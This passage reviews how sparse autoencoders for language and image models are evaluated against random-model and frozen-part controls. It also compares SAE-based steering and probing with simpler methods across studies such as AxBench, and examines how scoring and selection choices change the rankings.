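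The main SAEs were all TopK SAEs with 32 active features per token and a dictionary with 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE and acted as the judge in the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that the judge rated a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

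In the largest model, results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for trained and randomized models. Heap and colleagues tried ten times as much SAE training data in two models, and it made little difference.

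Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison because a randomized model has almost no loss to recover. It predicts text very badly whether it uses its own activations, the SAE's reconstruction or zeros.

A measure of how many different words a feature responds to did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the passages with its strongest activations and computed the share $p_t$ of the total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

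$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomized models it stayed lower. For example, one randomized model had a feature in a middle layer that fired on the word "small" and one in a later layer that fired on "tasks". Entropy was also high for the negative control, whose features made no sense, so it does not measure quality by itself. But only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a high autointerpretability score.

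Single-word features probably explain much of the tie, because "fires on the word *small*" is an easy explanation to write and check. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results as valid but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. The commenter was not very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

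It is less obvious why a random network should produce interpretable features at all. Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has few active entries, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A random matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

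One explanation is that random layers preserve sparse structure already in the data. The same few entries are active but have new directions, so an SAE can still find them. The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed plain random noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

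They also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing beyond what a random model provides. Representing individual words is useful to a trained model, and subtracting the random model's score also removes the SAE's credit for finding those representations. The excess therefore measures what training the language model added, which may be less than what the SAE correctly identified.

### Known features in synthetic data

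In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the first experiment did without a language model. It built lists of 100 activations from 3,200 known directions $f_i$, chosen at random:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if direction $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 directions were active at a time. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and L0. Korznikov and colleagues compared each true direction with the most similar feature in the SAE.

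When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

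In a more realistic version, some directions were active on 6 percent of inputs and others on only 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common.

These percentages weight every direction equally. With the rates used here, the most common fraction $q$ of the directions accounts for about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all firings. An SAE that recovered only the most common 8 percent would cover 55 percent of firings, and one that recovered the top 43 percent would cover 99 percent. Equal weighting is the right way to test whether an SAE found the dictionary, and three designs failed that test. But weighting by firings makes it less surprising that they reconstructed fairly well.

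The choice of synthetic test also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger one with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, including correlated directions and hierarchies like animal, dog and golden retriever. Matryoshka recovered the directions best, despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues then ran their own four designs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka came last:

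| Design | Recovery at L0 of 20 | Recovery at L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka above both JumpReLU and BatchTopK. They did not test TopK, so its first place does not conflict with their ranking. They paired learned and true directions one to one and averaged over the pairs, while the other score uses the best match for each direction, so several true directions can share one learned feature. Training and L0 also differed, and Matryoshka had dead features at low L0 in the original study. We can't tell which of these differences reversed the order without scoring the same SAEs both ways.

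### SAEs with a random part

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE. They used three controls:

| Control | Fixed at random | Still trained |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | The direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction | The encoder, which decides when and how strongly each feature fires |
| Frozen Encoder | The directions that the encoder looks for in the activations | The threshold for firing and the decoder |
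| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Roughly the decoder directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | The encoder, and the decoder within this limit |

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text. These results are for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probing scores come from SAEBench's sparse probing test, with one feature per concept, and the editing scores come from its RAVEL test.

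| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline claim is that the controls match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder, which is far behind trained SAEs on editing. The editing score comes from a different control, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which trails them by 0.06 on probing.

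These controls are hard to beat because so much of the SAE is still trained. With a frozen decoder, the encoder alone has about 170 million trainable weights. Autointerpretability and probing depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines, so freezing the decoder leaves the part they measure trainable. A near-tie therefore shows that an SAE can have interpretable features without learning their output directions. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant control here, and it did much worse. On probing, it kept about 60 percent of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. Only about 30 percent of its features had an autointerpretability score above 0.7, though it is still remarkable that so many features with random input directions have usable explanations.

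The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $w_0$ has the form

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $w_0$. Training can therefore give a feature a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction it needs. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any of the features is below $10^{-315}$. That concerns representing the direction exactly, and a feature can lean far toward a direction without reaching it.

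They also tried stricter limits. With a limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a new direction, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69. This supports their view that probing and editing scores depend little on what the decoder learns. They chose the original limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5 percent of training, it explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved.

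Some of the ties come from how the editing test is scored. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, one control for JumpReLU seems to have collapsed during training, since it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51. The trained SAEs could hardly edit anything at these two layers, so ties there are weak evidence about random features, and only layer 12 provides an informative comparison.

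The trained SAEs usually beat the controls, though not by much. Across both designs, three places in the models and several controls, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the controls "match" the trained SAEs overall. With only three seeds, these tests could also have missed small differences. The interpretability scores came from a single run with 200 features per SAE.

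When a trained SAE and a control nearly tie on a test, a high score on that test is poor evidence that the SAE learned whatever the control held fixed. The two SAEs may still have different features, and the trained one may still have learned something useful. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and examining the gap on each test separately.

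### Tests that favor untrained SAEs

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a published follow-up, describes its audit of SAEBench as complementary to these results. Chanin ran each test five times on one fixed SAE and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be to count as different. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder.

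Chanin also scored SAEs repeatedly during training. When the tests deleted 500 features, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training progressed, as if an untrained SAE were better. With only ten deletions, scores on spurious correlation removal still fell for two of the four SAEs, both BatchTopK. Both tests are among the five on which Matryoshka had led in SAEBench.

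Even if every random control scores badly on a test, the test can still rank a perfect SAE below trained ones. To check for this, Chanin built a perfect SAE for synthetic data, using the true directions and activations. With ten deletions, the spurious correlation removal test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Klotz and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in SAEs for images. They used two datasets: CUB, which has bird photographs with 312 labeled attributes such as a striped breast, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labeled objects. Their SAEs decomposed the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations.

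Their own matching score treats a feature as a detector for an attribute and computes its F1. Because an SAE may split one attribute among several features, a second version builds a group of up to three, starting with the best feature and adding others that cover images the group has missed. The group detects the attribute if any member fires.

A feature for tennis might match the label "sports ball" merely because the two occur together. To catch this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. Their second score is

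$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features matched to the new attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed attribute. Features unaffected by the edit score zero, which gives the measure a natural floor.

With CLIP, the check gave these results:

| Measure | What it rewards | Result of the check |
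|---|---|---|
| CKNNA | Images that are neighbors in the original model stay neighbors in the SAE | Untrained SAE scored above trained ones |
| MS | A feature's strongest images resemble each other | Hardly changed on either dataset |
| FMS | A predictor can link features to attributes | Hardly changed on birds, passed on everyday scenes |
| Matching score | Features detect labeled attributes | Passed |
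| TAPAScore | Matched features respond to edits | Passed, with controls near zero |

CKNNA probably fails because random projections roughly preserve distances. An untrained SAE can therefore keep an image's neighbors even if none of its features are meaningful, while training for sparsity may change which images are neighbors. CKNNA may still be useful for checking neighborhoods, but it can't show that one SAE is more interpretable than another. The comparison is also a little unfair to MS, because MS scores individual features and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over whole SAEs, a use they acknowledge it wasn't designed for.

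Subtracting the untrained SAE's matching score mainly affects comparisons between dictionary sizes, since designs of the same size can share a control. It also exposed a weak matching procedure, which used activation strength and allowed one feature per attribute. For birds, this procedure did worse on trained SAEs than on the untrained one.

A large excess did not guarantee a good response to edits. For TopK on birds, the excess kept growing until the dictionary had 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On this evidence, a researcher who chose the dictionary size by the excess alone would get features that match the labels without tracking the attributes. Both scores depend on the labels, which were sometimes wrong. For example, a visibly striped bird lacked the label "striped".

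### Choosing a control

The controls answer different questions, so researchers can't substitute one for another:

| What is random | Explanation of a high score that a clear lead rules out |
|---|---|
| The language model's weights | The text and the architecture alone produce the score |
| The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time | The judge succeeds without any stable link between words and activations |
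| The whole SAE | The model's activations and a large choice of features are enough |
| The SAE's encoder | Random firing patterns are enough if the decoder and thresholds adapt |
| The SAE's decoder | Random output directions are enough if the encoder adapts |
| The activations | Common labels and a large choice of features are enough |

An untrained control can use either a model's original starting weights or newly drawn random ones. In Pythia, the starting weights gave results further from the trained model's than the new weights did, especially in the larger models. A study that used only the starting weights would therefore have reported a larger effect of training. Heap and colleagues suspect the two controls differed because their new weights matched the scale of the trained ones.

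The choice of control can also change which method comes first. The scores of Korznikov and colleagues for editing on layer 12 of Gemma provide an example:

| Score | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Excess over Frozen Decoder | 0.166 | 0.171 |
| Excess over Frozen Encoder | 0.079 | 0.099 |
| Excess over Soft-Frozen Decoder | −0.008 | −0.017 |

JumpReLU leads on the first three rows and BatchTopK on the last, but the gaps are at most 0.02. Scores vary by 0.02 to 0.05 between seeds, so these gaps are not evidence that either design is better.

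A larger reversal could occur if two designs get their scores from different sources. In an invented example, design A scores 0.85, its random-model control 0.80 and its Frozen Decoder 0.65. Design B scores 0.80, its random-model control 0.65 and its Frozen Decoder 0.75. Subtracting the random-model score puts B ahead, with 0.15 against A's 0.05, because many of A's features would have appeared without a trained model. Subtracting the Frozen Decoder score puts A ahead, with 0.20 against B's 0.05, because B gains little from learning its output directions. The first comparison is more useful for finding out what a language model has learned, and the second for deciding whether to train the decoder.

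Beating a random control also doesn't prove that a feature represents what it appears to. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) linked each SAE feature in two Pythia models to the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature fired. A feature passed the test if this token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features, which included random directions, scrambled features and nearly dead ones, failed. The study then deleted strongly linked features one at a time and checked whether this hurt predictions of the linked token more than other predictions. It did for 45 percent of the features, compared with 0.5 percent of control features with similar activity. The link is therefore informative, but more than half of the features that passed had no confirmed effect on their linked token.

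## Steering and probing against simpler methods, 2025 and 2026

An SAE that beats a random control shows only that training contributed something. Users also need to know whether it beats simpler methods that do the same job, which several groups tested in 2025. Their results depend heavily on how they chose the features, settings and test concepts for each method. These choices are normalization in the broad sense, because they determine which items count and what an SAE has to beat.

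### How AxBench scores steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen ways to steer a language model toward a concept. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept was Neuronpedia's description of one SAE feature, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

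SAEs and the simpler steering methods each supply a direction $w$, which is added to the activation $h$ of every token:

$$h' = h + s\,m\,w$$

Here $m$ is the largest activation along the direction in some reference text and $s$ is the steering factor. A low factor has no visible effect, and a high one produces nonsense. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

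$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen recorded two answers that show the effect. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model gave the French for "good evening" and then advised drinking responsibly. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a harmonic mean of 1.5 and an ordinary average of 1.67. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. It got 2, 0 and 1, which gives a harmonic mean of 0 and an ordinary average of 1.

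The harmonic mean is a sensible choice here because a model that ignores the steering completely can score 0, 2 and 2, which gives an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. The choice can also change which method wins. Suppose one method always scores 1, 1 and 1, while another scores 2, 2 and 2 on 40 percent of answers and misses the concept on the rest, scoring 0, 2 and 2. The second method wins on ordinary averages, 1.6 to 1.0, but loses on harmonic means, 0.8 to 1.0.

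The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1. SAEs averaged 0.165, so at least 83 percent of their answers scored zero.

Wu and colleagues chose the steering factor separately for every method and concept. They generated answers to ten instructions with 14 factors, picked the best factor on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. These are the main results:

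| Method | How it works | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
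| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and add the concept | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE | The output direction of the feature with that description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | The direction that best separates text with and without the concept | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

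SAEs have lower average scores than even the difference in means, which needs no training beyond computing two means. But the difference in means beat the SAE on only 59 percent of concepts, counting ties as half, so its lead is less decisive than the average scores suggest.

### Labels, tuning and search

Wrong concept descriptions hurt only the SAEs, even though the concept list seems to favor them because every concept comes from an SAE feature. Neuronpedia's descriptions of these features are often wrong or too shallow. If a feature described as "legal vocabulary" really promotes the word "lawyer", the SAE loses points for missing legal vocabulary. The methods that need training data instead use 144 passages per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of these to match the description, and the other half are ordinary answers from the model being steered. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor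 descriptions explain part of the SAEs' low score.

They also let SAEs use the same 144 passages, by picking whichever feature best separated the passages with the concept from those without it. On detection, the benchmark's other task, this raised the probability of ranking a passage with the concept above one without it from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the 0.942 of the difference in means. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe shows even more clearly that a feature or direction can respond to a concept without producing it, with 0.940 on detection and almost the lowest steering score of all.

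For the methods that learn a direction, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by detection performance, to save computation, and then used the same settings for steering. Some of these methods may therefore steer better than the table shows. They also tuned on ten concepts that reappear in the main test, although ten out of 500 can't have mattered much. The SAEs were already trained, and those for the smaller model were trained on the version before instruction training.

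The form of the edit also affects the score. Fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value, as Templeton and colleagues had done, scored 0.088 on average, about half as much as adding the feature's direction. The search for a steering factor, however, gave SAEs an advantage over prompting and fine-tuning, which have no such factor and got one attempt per instruction. AxBench did not treat all methods alike, but the differences don't all favor the same methods, and prompting's lead is very large.

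### Choosing features by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. They distinguished features that track the model's input from features that affect its output. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary", and amplifying it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". Another promotes the word "hair", and amplifying it by a moderate factor made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

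To find the second kind, they first list the 20 tokens that a feature's output direction favors most. They then run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

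In a first test, features with high output scores produced more of their 20 tokens when steered, but the test is partly circular because the same 20 tokens define both measures. AxBench is a more independent test. The next table gives the scores on Gemma-2-9B. The first row and the last three rows are results from Wu and colleagues.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
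| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues conclude that good feature selection improves SAE steering two- to threefold and makes it competitive with supervised methods. At layer 31, the SAE outperforms ReFT-r1. At layer 20, they report that it reaches 90.7 percent of the best activation-based method, but that figure is its ratio to LoRA. Its ratio to ReFT-r1 is 87 percent.

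The larger problem is in the second row, where rerunning the test without any selection raised the SAE's score from 0.191 to 0.293 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.387 at layer 31. At layer 31, that is three quarters of the total improvement. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be responsible. They used a different judge from AxBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each rating over the five answers before taking the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages.

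The second order, averaging the ratings first, never gives a lower score and can give a much higher one. If one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both score zero, so their average is zero. The second order gives average ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. Steering often produces such answers, where the concept crowds out the instruction in one and is missing from the next. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting come straight from AxBench and were not raised in this way, so the SAE's win at layer 31 is not reliable. The fair comparison for the selection itself is with the rerun, where it raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

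Selection also changed which concepts the SAEs were scored on. In AxBench each concept belongs to one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept, while the other methods' averages still cover all 500. In an invented example, an SAE scores 0.6 on 100 concepts and 0.1 on the other 400, and ReFT-r1 scores 0.9 and 0.55 on the same groups. Over all 500 concepts, ReFT-r1 leads by 0.62 to 0.20. Keeping only the SAE's best 100 concepts raises its average to 0.60, which looks almost level with ReFT-r1's 0.62, although ReFT-r1 is still 0.3 ahead on those 100. Rescoring the other methods on the remaining concepts would have shown whether the SAEs had caught up.

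### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced all the concepts with tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For each forum, they matched SAE features to these labels using a calibrated F1, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, trying 20 strengths on 20 instructions. They chose each feature's strength by repeated cross-validation, selecting it on three quarters of the answers and scoring it on the rest.

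With tags from several forums, SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers tested in this model, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen had developed their method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums tested whether it generalizes. The method did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with the public SAEs for that model.

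They present individual strengths as an improvement over AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. AxBench actually chose a factor for every concept, though from fewer answers. The finer search probably explains little of the gain, because 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as low as in AxBench. Arad and colleagues' rerun failed this valuable check.

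The two remaining factors, the choice of features and the new labels, both seem to help. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random ones when paired with their old Neuronpedia descriptions. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results, because the remaining selection steps depend only on when a feature fires.

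The new concepts are also easier. Prompting scored clearly higher on them too, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than a typical Neuronpedia description. LoRA might have improved as well, but its scores come from AxBench's concepts. The near-tie therefore compares SAEs on 50 well-matched tags per forum with LoRA on 500 descriptions that nobody had selected for LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the concept rating, the only one that depends on the label, was almost as high for SAEs as for prompting. This is good evidence that steering with the features produces the tagged concepts, but it doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA.

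The judge also adds some noise. It gave 0 for the concept "training" to an answer full of the word "hypertrophy", and 0 for "Spain" to code with a comment in Spanish. In a small trial, students rated somewhat more generously than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favors one method.

The comparisons differ in several respects at once:

| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
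|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts for SAEs | 500 descriptions per layer | Those whose features pass the filter | The 50 best-matched tags per forum |
| Concepts for LoRA | The same 500 | All 500 | AxBench's 500 |
| Selection of SAE features | None, or by detection | By effect on output | By tags, then effect on output |
| LoRA rerun under the new conditions | – | No | No |
| Prompting rerun | – | No | Yes |

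The best way to select features is still an open question. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Features with directions similar to a linear probe's for the behavior tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that SAEs split one useful direction among several features.

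### Do interpretability scores predict steering?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more explainable features are also better for steering. They compared 90 SAEs, covering five designs, six sparsity levels and three models, using SAEBench's method to score explanations and AxBench's to score steering. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so the SAE with the better explanations also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. This is better than chance, but autointerpretability scores are still a weak basis for choosing an SAE for steering.

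They then selected features by how much turning up a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Unlike the output score, this measure ignores which tokens the feature promotes. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.082, not distinguishable from zero.

The preprint of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, rather than with the resulting score, and found a correlation of −0.069. Percentage gains favor SAEs that start low. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200 percent, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100 percent, even though it scores higher both before and after selection. Since more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, dividing by the starting score pushes the correlation down. The sign of the estimate changed between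 versions, though neither value is significant.

The other number is 52.52 percent, the headline figure for how much the new measure, token confidence, beats the output score. Selecting features by token confidence raised steering scores by an average of 127.6 percent over unselected features, compared with 75.1 percent for selecting by the output score. The difference is 52.5 percentage points of the unselected score. Relative to the output score's own results, which the claim suggests as the baseline, the improvement is about 30 percent.

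The choice of selection method also changes which SAE design looks best. These are the steering scores on Gemma-2-9B:

| Design | No selection | By output score | By token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.353 |
| Gated | 0.122 | 0.389 | 0.143 |
| JumpReLU | 0.113 | 0.157 | 0.258 |
| ReLU | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| TopK | 0.174 | 0.187 | 0.300 |

Each column has a different winner. The gated design ranks first in the second column but last in the third, where ReLU, the weakest design on the usual reconstruction-sparsity curve, ranks first. Some of these differences are probably noise, because Wang and colleagues started from only 100 features per SAE and the selected groups are small. BatchTopK is the only design that does well under both kinds of selection.

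Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with a low L0 steered about as well as denser ones. They contrast this with this paper's finding that low L0 matters, but the two results are compatible. This paper's finding is about the correlation between interpretability and steering, which was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, fell to 0.18 at 160 and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. A correlation can be high in a group of SAEs that all steer badly, so explanations may be a better guide to steering in sparse SAEs even if sparse SAEs don't steer any better. Each correlation rests on only 15 SAEs from three models, so part of it may reflect differences between the models.

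### Probes on SAE features

If an SAE's dictionary separates a model's concepts, a probe that reads a few of its features should need less data and be harder to mislead than one that reads raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness.

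Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The ordinary probes used raw activations with five methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The setting for each ordinary method was chosen from ten options. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.

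Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would be misleading, because the side with more candidates has more chances to score high by luck. Suppose ten probes all have a true score of 0.90, and their test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of five would score about 0.923 on average and the best of all ten about 0.931, so adding five probes that are no better than the first five would appear to raise performance by 0.008.

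Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they choose the best probe on validation data, then measure its score on test data. They do this once with only ordinary probes and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs are useful to someone who already has the other methods, the second test score should be higher.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, so they tried four:

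- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, where between 5 and 95 percent of the examples were positive.
- Wrong labels, for up to half of the training examples.
- Shifted inputs, such as test sentences in another language, for eight tasks.

Under the first two conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but adding them did not meaningfully improve results on average. For wrong labels and shifted inputs, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on shifted inputs. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant improved scores on two of the shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, so some probes had relied on accidental patterns in the training data.

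The comparison was not perfectly even. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer where ordinary probes worked best, which may not be the best layer for SAEs. They also chose which SAEs to use after seeing average test scores across all tasks, which favored the SAEs. They found that denser SAEs and more features per probe worked better, so probing one or a few features, as SAEBench does, tests SAEs where they are most interpretable but not most accurate.

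SAEs initially had an advantage in finding accidental patterns, spotting mislabeled data and detecting properties spread over many tokens, but each advantage disappeared when the researchers improved the ordinary method. In the many-token case, earlier work had let SAE probes combine features from a whole passage, whereas ordinary probes usually read only the last token. If the relevant fact appears in the first sentence, the last token may carry little trace of it, and the SAE probe can win because it uses more of the text. A fair comparison therefore requires an ordinary probe that also reads the whole passage.

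Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar negative results in March 2025, when it tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from the training data. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Its evidence is not fully independent of the 113-task study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both. It also covers only one task, on which the ordinary probe left almost no room for improvement.

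### What equal treatment means

One way to make the comparison fair is to give each method equal data. AxBench offered every method the same 144 labeled passages, but an SAE can use them only to choose among its existing features, while ReFT-r1 can build a new direction. However, the SAE has already learned from a huge amount of unlabeled text. Leaving that training out of the comparison makes sense if a public SAE exists for the model. Otherwise the comparison should include it, along with the work of generating the 144 passages for ReFT-r1, which costs less than a cent per concept.

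Equal search is harder to define for prompting. Trying twenty strengths for an SAE feature and twenty for a difference in means is the same amount of search, but a prompt has no strength to vary, only an unlimited number of possible wordings. AxBench tried one prompt per concept. Prompting would probably have led by more if it had been given as many attempts as the steering methods.

For someone choosing a tool, the most useful comparison is each method at its best, with two restrictions. Features, settings and prompts must be chosen on separate data, as in the "quiver of arrows", and every method must be tested on the same concepts. A method that works for only some concepts should get its real score, or a zero, on the others. The replies to AxBench did not test every method on the same concepts, so they show that SAE features can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that SAEs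 have caught up with LoRA.

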